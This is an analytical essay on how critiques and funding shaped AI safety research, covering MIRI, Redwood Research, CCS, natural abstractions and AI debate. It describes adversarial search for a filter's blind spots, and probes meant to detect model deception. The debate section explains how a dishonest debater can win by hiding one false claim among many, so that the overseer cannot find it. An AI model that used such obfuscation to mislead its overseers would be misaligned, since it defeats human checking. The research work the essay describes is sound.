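MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable on the whole. It also had a substantial defence, because trying to combine the methods in *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led to logical induction, a result it considered much more important than either paper. The first method respects logical relations between claims. The second learns from patterns, so after seeing many digits of π it would give a distant digit the same chance of being a 3 as a 5. Simple ways of doing these two jobs turned out to be incompatible. No outside reviewer had assessed logical induction, because MIRI hadn't finished writing it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

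Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He wrote that he wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning describe calculations that no computer could ever finish, so he regarded even a double-exponential method as progress. He also thought double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected other researchers to do that kind of work without MIRI's help.

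He traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than they were about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily influence which kind of AI people built first. Open Philanthropy had asked the outside reviewers about novelty and difficulty. Neither belief depends on how difficult the theorems were, so the reviewers could hardly have changed his mind.

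One adviser also suggested, much as Karnofsky had four years earlier, that people might build tools but never agents. Soares said the distinction made little difference to the value of the research, and that he planned to write more about it.

The reviews led to one definite correction. An outside reviewer found gaps in a central proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* and said they left its results unproven, but suspected the gaps could be fixed. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, wrote out the missing steps, and MIRI updated the paper. The same reviewer asked why MIRI hadn't used a standard method of averaging forecasts. Soares answered that one section of the paper described an environment designed to make that method fail.

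Soares recorded his predictions before any reviews arrived. He gave the outside reviews of *Inductive Coherence* a 60% chance of being "meh" and a 20% chance each of being "good" or "bad". He was more pessimistic about *Asymptotic Convergence*, with 8% for "good", but said he would be quite surprised if anybody called the result incorrect. He was mostly right about how the papers would be received, but too confident about the proof.

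Yudkowsky had also explained in advance why experts might be unimpressed. He expected real advances in safety to have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem. He may be right, but if MIRI expected a lukewarm review whether or not it was making progress, getting one would give it no reason to stop.

The choice of papers may also have put MIRI at a disadvantage. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers might contribute. Soares thought that a paper the reviewers didn't assess, on how agents can learn to predict one another, would have impressed outsiders more, and he gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" review. Still, a stronger sample would have helped MIRI's reputation more than its case for the research, since the advisers mainly doubted that the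 problems mattered.

### From theorems to public communication

MIRI announced a second research agenda, based on machine learning, in May 2016 and continued its agent foundations work alongside it. Open Philanthropy had probably begun its inquiries by then, but it didn't publish its verdict until September. In its response to the reviews, MIRI said that years of conversations with GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had helped refine its views, so it is plausible that they had some influence on the new agenda.

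MIRI then made a bigger change. From 2017 to 2020, by its own account, its main focus was a new group of research directions that involved a lot of engineering. Open Philanthropy had complained that MIRI's staff had very little experience of machine learning, and had argued that safety research probably works best alongside the latest AI systems. The timing and general direction of the change suggest that this criticism may have influenced it, but deep learning was advancing quickly, and many researchers who had never read the reviews were moving in the same direction.

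These directions didn't become MIRI's lasting programme. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had spent several years "reorienting and exploring different options" before making policy and communications its top priority. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI's leaders had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long period. They continued to support some technical research.

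MIRI's reasons overlap with the advisers' on one point. In 2016 the advisers warned that agent foundations would be of little use if deep learning produced transformative AI soon, and by 2024 MIRI also thought that time was short. But the advisers wanted MIRI, or somebody else, to do research closer to existing systems, whereas MIRI concluded that nobody's research was likely to be fast enough, including the kind the advisers preferred.

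In 2016, Soares was already more pessimistic than the advisers about making AI safe without a deep theory of its reasoning. Someone with that belief who sees companies building powerful systems without such a theory will naturally look for a way to stop them. On this reading, MIRI reached its new strategy by following a view its reviewers had rejected. The eight years between the reviews and the change also make a direct link unlikely.

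MIRI changed its management at the same time, promoting Malo Bourgon from chief operating officer to chief executive. Its communications changed more, though not towards the softer tone its funder, Open Philanthropy, had had in mind. Open Philanthropy had criticised MIRI for writing in an "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way that put off mainstream AI researchers. In 2024 MIRI put communication ahead of technical research, as it explained in a follow-up post on its strategy, to persuade the public and governments to stop AI development.

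### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021, had a more practical agenda. It wanted to find out whether people could build an AI system that would never make a particular kind of error, even on inputs chosen to cause one. This matters where a single failure could be catastrophic, because a system with an excellent average record can still fail in such a case.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used fictional injuries as a harmless substitute for catastrophe. A language model trained on fan fiction generated continuations of a story, and a second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each continuation was to describe someone getting injured. The system rejected any continuation that scored above a threshold. Redwood could set the threshold very low because the generator could always produce another continuation.

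Injuries were hard to detect because writers can describe them without using any of the obvious words. In an invented example, "the saw slipped, and Tom never played the piano again" mentions no wound or blood. Redwood used adversarial training to address this. People searched for passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, and Redwood added these to the training data. A software tool helped people look for the classifier's weak points.

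Even before adversarial training, the filter reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. At that rate, someone reading filtered continuations at random would have to read about 33,000 to find one failure. But contractors who used the tool found one every 13 minutes. Adversarial training doubled that time to 26 minutes, which was still far from eliminating failures.

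Redwood first reported that contractors using the tool found failures at about one-thousandth of the cost of random reading. A reader objected that this was weak evidence for the tool, because contractors without it would also do far better than chance. Redwood ran the missing comparison and found that the tool made contractors only about twice as fast at finding mild failures, though its researchers had the impression that the tool helped more with serious ones. It added the new experiments to its paper. Redwood changed its claim because of an outsider's comment, but the project was about to end for other reasons.

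### Redwood's own verdict

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* explained that the team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Redwood believed this would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. It would presumably have required new techniques, which other researchers could then have tried on more dangerous systems. Redwood acknowledged that it had not achieved this goal.

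The researchers saw ways to improve the project, such as defining "injury" differently or training the generator itself instead of only filtering its output. But these changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the researchers thought they could learn faster from simpler artificial problems. So they stopped mainly because of an internal result and their judgement about how best to use their time.

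By the end of 2022, Redwood had changed its research. It had also used the retrospective to correct its first announcement, which had made the results sound better than they were. One reader later praised the retrospective as an example of researchers admitting an overstatement and moving on.

### The anonymous critics

In 2023 two AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and the other more junior, began publishing *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* under the name Omega. They said signing their names would be professionally unwise. They chose to review organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, starting with Redwood.

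The critics' main complaints, as a reader listed them in *Critiques of Redwood Research*, were that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning staff, had too little contact with other machine-learning researchers, produced disappointing output for its funding, and had problems with its working culture. Redwood had grown quickly and then shrunk through several rounds of layoffs and other departures. About ten people had left and about ten researchers remained.

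By the critics' own account, Redwood had begun changing direction before their critique appeared, so the critique can't have caused those changes. They understood that Redwood had largely dropped adversarial training, and they reported that it was moving away from its next major subject, a kind of interpretability that tries to identify the circuits inside a network. Redwood's later work on AI control did come after the critique, but the order of events alone doesn't show that the critique led to it.

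Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, disputed some of the details. The critics had put Redwood's funding at $20 million, and he pointed out that about a third of this paid for Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. He agreed with a commenter that the right comparison for the injury classifier was earlier work on examples that people write to fool a model, but said the one model he had tried from Meta's Dynabench project seemed much less robust than Redwood's.

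He conceded more on the central question of output. He wrote that Redwood's leaders thought most of their expected value lay in futures where they produced more valuable research per dollar than they had so far. This is close to what the critics were asking for, but Redwood had just abandoned its first big project and probably would have reached the same view without them.

Most of the critique's complaints concerned whom Redwood hired, how it treated them and whom it talked to, so the critique was better suited to changing management than research. When one reader asked for specific remedies, Omega replied that the post had taken at least 50 hours and that future reports might include remedies. Omega also admitted that showing the final version to a few more readers before publication would have caught some mistakes.

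Anonymity made the critique harder to use. The critics warned readers that they might have something to gain, but nobody could check whether they were rivals, former employees or disinterested colleagues. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* argued that people should be able to face their accusers, and that anyone could abuse a system in which unnamed critics call for an organisation to stop hiring or raising money. But if criticism endangers careers in such a small field, banning anonymity would silence some of the best-informed critics.

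### Conjecture

The next review in the series covered Conjecture, a London company led by Connor Leahy. The critics doubted its research partly because its staff, including its leaders, had a limited research record. They gave Leahy credit for publicly admitting a mistake in one of his past projects, but they thought the project showed a lack of rigour and had seen no sign that he had changed much.

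Most of what they wanted from him had little to do with technical research and would not have required Conjecture to change any experiments. They said they would think better of him if Conjecture produced a solid plan for balancing profit with safety, if he and the company described themselves more accurately to outsiders, and if he acknowledged his part in founding Stability AI, a company that builds image generators.

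One reader, apparently Oliver Habryka, whose grant note had prompted Turner's request for objections in 2019, disagreed strongly with both critiques. In the comments on Omega's Effective Altruism Forum page, he still offered to help with future ones. He thought the most important part of the Conjecture post was its evidence about the character of the people in charge. He wanted the field to discuss leaders' character more openly after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety.

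## When did a technical critique lead to a repair instead of a retreat?

When a method or theorem depends on one bad step, a critic who finds it gives other people something specific to replace. A review of a whole organisation rarely identifies a fault that can be fixed so quickly. Critics found specific faults in contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of looking for a language model's beliefs, in John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions, and in a plan to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. Work on all three continued in an altered form, though not always by the same people, and some of the repairs have failed.

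### Looking for beliefs without labels

Anyone with enough true and false statements can train a linear probe to tell them apart. But if people mislabel the hard cases, the probe learns what people believe. ARC described this problem in its work on eliciting latent knowledge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth must be logically consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features would behave this way.

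Their method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. They then train a linear probe, p, which turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

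loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the activation for the "Yes" version and x⁻ the activation for the "No" version. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. The table shows the loss for some invented probes.

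| Probe's response to "Are cats mammals?" | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Confident no | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

CCS assigns the same loss to a confident yes and a confident no, so training doesn't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. This gave CCS a small advantage, because its reported accuracy could never fall below 50%. They also described a way to choose between the readings without labels, but didn't use it in their evaluation.

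Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that a model would imitate the mistakes while still representing the right answers internally. For one model, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

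The CCS paper attracted a lot of interest among alignment researchers. A group at Google that included Rohin Shah spent a long time trying to turn CCS into a deception detector, which would compare the beliefs CCS recovered from a model with the model's statements. Their difficulties led to the most thorough critique of the method.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The table shows the flaw. Swapping a probe's two numbers for one question reverses its answer but doesn't change the loss. The same swap works for any set of questions, so a probe with any pattern of answers can have a loss as low as one that tracks the truth.

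*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved this in two theorems. The first applies to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as containing the letter z. A probe has a loss of exactly 0 if it gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with the property, and the reverse for every question without it. The second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, shows how to convert any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers, without changing its loss.

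These theorems refute the argument for CCS but don't prove that CCS fails. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these patterns, and training may happen to favour truth over the rest. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the simplest experiment, the task was to decide whether a film review was positive. The researchers added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting values, and in a substantial number of runs CCS perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

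One reader couldn't see how this was possible, because both versions of a prompt end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same number and have a high loss. The researchers replied that the probe must have found a combination of two features: whether the text ends in "Banana" and whether its label is the negative one. The model would have to represent that combination as a separate direction. The reader thought it would be shocking if models did this in general. The researchers said they had seen it in their own unpublished plots of the activations, but they regarded any wider pattern as speculation.

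They next replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in a model finetuned to follow instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In a subtler version, Alice correctly answered sample questions about the topics of texts, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies. Two standard ways of finding groups in data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, mostly gave the right answer.

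The Alice experiments matter more for safety than the banana experiments, because a powerful model will represent what various people believe as well as what is true, and both can be consistent. But they are weaker evidence, because, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, a probe could appear to detect Alice's opinion when it only checks whether two words in the prompt match. Farquhar and colleagues also looked for cases in which CCS probes tracked the mistaken beliefs of political groups, but mostly got inaccurate probes that disagreed with one another.

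The prompt also affected CCS when no distraction was added. On questions that invite common misconceptions, CCS became more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the right prompt.

The original results had already suggested that consistency contributed little. Burns and colleagues had also used PCA to find the direction in which the difference between each question's two activations varied most. This method ignores consistency, yet it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons pointed out the similarity in May 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the two methods tended to give the same answers. Most of the success seems to have come from writing each question in two versions.

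### What became of CCS?

Burns had conceded part of the criticism in advance. When his paper came out, he wrote that it didn't show that researchers could separate what a model believes from what a human would say. He expected a model to have only a few features that resembled truth, so he thought researchers could list them all and use further tests to identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. They thanked Burns for comments on their drafts, so he engaged with the critique, though this doesn't show that he accepted it.

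The critics retreated from CCS, which they had hoped to use. They now thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy, and about 70% likely that the same was true of the wider family of methods that look for consistency without labels. Other researchers worked on the repair.

Some later papers kept the probe from contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the objection that the most prominent feature left after CCS normalises the activations may not be knowledge. It normalises them within clusters to remove distracting features, such as those created by adding the word "banana" to some prompts. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS training doesn't reliably find a good solution on every dataset, and recasts the search as an eigenvalue problem.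 *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps the original loss and adds new measures of how robust a model's knowledge is.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) made a larger change by applying consistency to a whole set of answers. In its version for large datasets, a model labels all the questions and a program removes contradictions. The researchers then divide the questions into groups. For each group, they train the model on the labels of the other groups, have it relabel the group left out, and remove any new contradictions. They then train on the new labels and repeat the process. A set of labels does well if the model can predict each part of it from the rest, which is a much stricter test than requiring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1.

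According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have matched the accuracy of training on correct labels. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect coherence to help. Many sets of answers will fit a small number of known labels, and the proposal is to choose the set that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model. This gives a reason to prefer some consistent answers to others, which the CCS loss lacked. But the pretrained model learned from human writing, so a mistake that many people share could also be highly coherent. The full procedure also needs some labels, whereas part of the appeal of CCS was that it needed none.

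The most direct test of whether the repairs worked came in March 2026, when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran CCS and several alternatives on data with prominent features unrelated to the right answer (*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*). Co-author Fabien Roger had published his own criticism of CCS in 2023 and commented on drafts of Farquhar's paper.

In one task, the prompt clearly asked whether political claims were true, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. In another, most methods sorted online comments by toxicity when the prompt asked about something else. On a mix of mathematical solutions and political value judgements, a method that repeatedly relabels examples ended up classifying every liberal answer as correct. Methods trained to spot malicious computer commands on data with few or no malicious examples performed poorly,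 and often got worse as those examples became rarer. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but no method reliably did well.

More than two years later, most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried still had the weakness that the bananas exposed. They warned that it could go unnoticed in practice, because people most need such methods when nobody has the right answers to check them against. They didn't test methods that finetune the model, so the newest approaches may do better.

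### Filling the gaps in a theory

John Wentworth's agenda rests on the claim, as LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* puts it, that for most systems the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. For example, a container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone in the next room can predict nearly everything about it that will affect them from its temperature and pressure. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people use, and many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. If it is, an advanced AI system would share many human concepts, and people might be able to find them inside it.

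Wentworth developed the natural abstractions agenda over several years in a long series of posts, mostly with informal definitions and proofs. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, March 2023) separated the agenda into explicit claims, formally proved some of its results and then criticised it. The critics did part of the repair themselves. Lawrence Chan proved the Telephone theorem, and Leon Lang proved an extension of a classical result about when a short summary can capture everything that matters in a large amount of data.

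The Telephone theorem is named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Each child can lose information about the original message but can't recover what earlier children lost. Far enough along the line, the children pass on whatever is left without losing more. Wentworth had treated this as support for the claim that distant information is low-dimensional, but that doesn't follow, because a line of perfect copyists would pass on a thousand-page book in full.

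Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited". He had relied on intuitions from physics to get from perfectly conserved information to a small amount of it, and now thought the step might be false in general. He accepted several other criticisms and said he was already working on some of them. But he defended his informal style, arguing that if researchers don't yet know the right formal version of an idea, they should sketch it at the level they do understand.

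His later work with David Lorell centres on natural latents. A latent is a hidden variable used to explain observations. Suppose two cameras film the same traffic light, and each image shows the light's colour and some random specks of its own. The colour is a natural latent because it meets two conditions: it accounts for everything the images have in common, and anyone can work it out from either image alone.

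| Candidate latent | Are the images independent once someone knows it? | Can someone work it out from either image? |
|---|---|---|
| The light's colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the left camera's specks | Yes | No |
| Nothing at all | No | Yes |

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to show when two agents can translate between their different pictures of the world. Suppose one observer thinks in terms of the light's colour and another uses a different variable, L, which also makes the images independent. The colour can still be computed from either image, and the two results always agree. Once L is fixed, these results are also independent, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So each value of L goes with just one colour, and anyone who knows L can work out the colour.

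Wentworth and Lorell prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for this kind of guarantee when agents make the same predictions about what they observe. The theorem has a clear use, but it only partly fills the gaps from 2023.

| Criticism from 2023 | After the work on natural latents |
|---|---|
| Theorems apply only in infinite limits | Mostly answered, because the guarantee tolerates small departures from the conditions |
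| No account of how a mind encodes an abstraction | Informal arguments only |
| No proof that the summaries are low-dimensional | Unanswered, because a natural latent can be any size |
| Definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables | Unanswered, because someone must choose the parts first |
| Little evidence that different minds learn the same abstractions | Translation is possible where natural latents exist, but whether real systems learn them is still an empirical question |

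*Natural Latents* gives two reasons for expecting minds to learn such variables. A system with limited capacity should tend to keep only what it needs to predict one part of the world from another, and a system that can't depend on any single input should track what several inputs share. The paper presents both as intuitions and describes the conditions as "a first step".

The critique probably influenced which gaps got attention, but Wentworth's reply suggests that he would have worked on at least some of them anyway. The critique didn't drive people away. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on the subject, and it lists Lang, one of the critics, as a co-author of a later paper on causality between levels of abstraction.

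### A flaw that insiders found

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human judge. In the recursive version, debater A breaks the question into smaller ones and answers each. Debater B challenges one of those answers, and A breaks it down in turn, until they reach a question simple enough for the judge to check. If A is wrong about the main question, at least one of the smaller answers must also be wrong, and B should be able to find it.

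Beth Barnes, who was then working on debate at OpenAI, reported in 2020 that one debater, B, might not be able to find the false claim in the argument of the other, A. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains the problem with her example of prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and A claims that it is prime. A divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. B can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, using tests that don't involve finding a factor, but locating the false claim would mean factoring the number. If B guesses, the chance of picking the right range is one in a million.

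In the obfuscated arguments problem, neither debater knows where the error in A's argument is, so A can win without any special skill. The judge can't side with B whenever an argument is too long to check, because an honest argument about a number that really is prime would look the same.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, helped design the 2025 protocol, in which B estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, B could assign 0.999999 to every range. A then has to choose a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, but A can't tell which range contains the factor, so it can't exploit B's ignorance. If A hides one error among the same number of claims in the next round, B's estimate is off by at most one in a trillion.

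The designers proved that an honest debater can win under this protocol without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that tiny errors in the probabilities don't change the answer to the main question. A's argument about the million ranges violates this assumption because a single false claim overturns the conclusion. The protocol therefore stops A from winning with such a fragile argument, but it also requires honest debaters to find more robust ones, which may not exist for some true claims.

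### What made a repair possible?

Each of these critiques showed that one inference was invalid but didn't dispute the research goal. Consistency doesn't show that an answer is what the model believes, information that persists over long distances isn't necessarily compact, and an argument that nobody has refuted may still be unsound. Researchers who accepted a critique knew what to replace, whereas the DeepMind team that stepped back from sparse autoencoders had no single faulty step to fix.

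However, ARC's researchers usually discarded a proposal once they had found a precise counterexample, so a counterexample alone isn't enough to produce a repair. The difference may lie in what researchers were willing to assume. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, whereas the repairs relied on assumptions that limit the cases their guarantees cover. The prover-estimator protocol assumes stable arguments, the theorem on natural latents assumes agents that already agree in their predictions, and the recent theory of coherence assumes a few labels.

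It also helped that the outside critics had tried to use or complete the work they criticised. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a working deception detector, and Chan, Lang and Jenner had to decide what each theorem said before they could prove it. This is probably why they could identify the exact step that failed. Such critics are unusual, since few people will spend months on an agenda they expect to reject.

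The proof showed that CCS needed some further way to distinguish a model's beliefs from everything else that is consistent, but it did not indicate what that might be. People kept trying to fix the method partly because a linear probe takes little computing power to train, and because Farquhar's experiments gave everyone an easy way to check whether a new version had the old fault.

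## Did changes in funding cause any of the shifts?

Anyone who can run a small public model can try to repair contrast-consistent search (CCS), but an agenda that employs several people for years needs a funder, who can change the research without publishing a criticism of it.

Funding can change a research agenda in three ways. A funder may refuse or end a grant, forcing researchers to find other money or stop. Researchers may propose what they know a funder likes instead of what they would otherwise have chosen. Or they may take on an employer or a product that brings its own goals. Dated grant records are good evidence of refusals but much weaker evidence of the influence of funders' preferences, because a researcher who guesses correctly what a funder wants never receives a refusal.

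### Grants from sceptical funders

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 for his work on impact measures, despite Oliver Habryka's doubts about the direction. A rejection could have discouraged the work. Without other researchers' endorsements, Habryka would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

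Turner then worked on impact measures for three more years. He gave intellectual reasons for stopping in 2022, and there is no sign that anyone had refused him further funding.

Open Philanthropy also paid for research it doubted. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After reviewing MIRI's work on agent foundations, it decided on $500,000. MIRI described this as the largest grant it had received.

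Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant at all. Its staff weren't sure of their own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work. They wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches, and thought MIRI deserved some support for having written in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

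The smaller grant limited MIRI's growth but didn't threaten its existing work. MIRI expected $1.6–2 million from other donors that year and had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. Open Philanthropy's money came to about a fifth to a quarter of MIRI's expected income.

A funder's preference could still have had some influence. Open Philanthropy cited MIRI's new machine-learning agenda as a reason to hope its research would improve, and warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. But MIRI had announced that agenda three months before the grant, and Open Philanthropy wasn't confident MIRI would be good at it.

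| Open Philanthropy's decision | Amount | Average per year | Its view of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger grant declined, 2016 | $3 million over two years | $1.5 million | Strong reservations |
| Grant of August 2016 | $500,000 over one year | $500,000 | Same reservations, held tentatively |
| Grant of October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | Still sceptical, but more convinced that the work might prove extremely valuable |
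| Grant of February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | $1.33 million | Much the same as before |

Open Philanthropy attributed the 2017 increase in its funding for MIRI mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

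That gave Open Philanthropy far more power over MIRI than it had in 2016. Yet it increased its support because of a theoretical result, in the same year that MIRI began to focus mainly on engineering-heavy research. MIRI may have known that Open Philanthropy generally favoured work closer to machine learning, but the grant itself gave MIRI no reason to abandon theory. The supplement recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* didn't depend on MIRI changing direction either.

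MIRI attributed its later move to policy and communications to pessimism about solving alignment in time, not to a shortage of money. The move didn't guarantee it an income. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI missed its $6 million target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. Then one donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave $10 million. His donation was larger than the three grants in the table combined, but it came about two years after MIRI announced its new priorities.

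### ARC and the collapse of FTX

Any loss of donations from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX came too late to have caused ARC's move to heuristic arguments. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month ARC published its paper on the approach, and ARC had already spent most of the previous year moving to it.

FTX's bankruptcy cost ARC money. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year and now believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside and later returned it to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called this an easy decision because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters would fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they wouldn't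 otherwise have attempted.

Since ARC had spent so little of the grant, it is also unlikely that FTX's money had paid for the turn to heuristic arguments.

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in general support in March 2022. It then recommended another $1.25 million over two years, which Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists under November. FTX's grant was for the same amount, and FTX collapsed that month, so this may have been the replacement ARC was counting on. But Open Philanthropy didn't mention FTX when it explained the grant, and ARC didn't name the supporters it had in mind. If the grant did replace FTX's, it would have reduced any pressure on ARC to change its research.

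Open Philanthropy described the work it was supporting in very broad terms, as alignment techniques that could work in existing systems and scale up to future ones. Both the search for a truthful reporter and the work on heuristic arguments fit that description. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy and sat on ARC's board, could also have conveyed Open Philanthropy's views to ARC in conversation. No published evidence shows that he or anyone else at Open Philanthropy encouraged ARC to choose heuristic arguments.

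### A decision inside Google DeepMind

The interpretability team that stepped back from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked for Google DeepMind and didn't depend on grants. Any financial pressure would therefore have been something like a cut in staff or computing time, or an instruction from managers to work on something else. No evidence of this has become public.

The team denied that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google. That is only weak evidence, because employees would have reason to deny it whether or not it was true. The release of Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the decision is stronger evidence, because a company that wanted to save money on SAEs would have had little reason to pay for another large collection of them.

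Commercial interests might have affected the choice of test. SAEs did badly at detecting harmful requests, which Google needs to do because it offers language models to the public, so the test was useful to the company as well as to science. But academics with no stake in Google's products had also asked for practical tests.

Open Philanthropy partly funded the Stanford study of steering, which was some of the evidence the team cited. Nothing suggests that the funder wanted SAEs to do badly, and the researchers might have done the study without its money.

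### From experiments to a product

The non-profit Ought is a clearer case of a product changing research. It studied factored cognition, or breaking a hard question into parts small enough to answer separately. For example, to find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, one can ask whether the patients knew which treatment they had, then whether there was a placebo, then whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Ought hoped that people could supervise a powerful AI system by checking steps like these instead of judging a complicated answer as a whole.

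Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano helped pay for Ought's first staff. Ought then ran experiments with people in place of machines. In one, participants evaluated arguments a step at a time. Ought (2020) reported that when participants saw only the main claim, they were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better with one or two layers of supporting argument, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

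It proposed larger arguments, more kinds of evidence and different instructions for participants, but the promised experiments didn't follow. Wei Dai later asked on the Alignment Forum what had happened and what that implied for this approach to alignment.

Ought had wrapped up the experiments at the end of 2019, though it wasn't short of money for them. In January 2020, the month it published the results, it received $1,593,333 in general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, which describes factored cognition as the subject of Ought's research. Ought also announced $3.8 million in donations around that time, which may include this grant. Because the grant was for general support, Ought could keep the money even if it changed its work.

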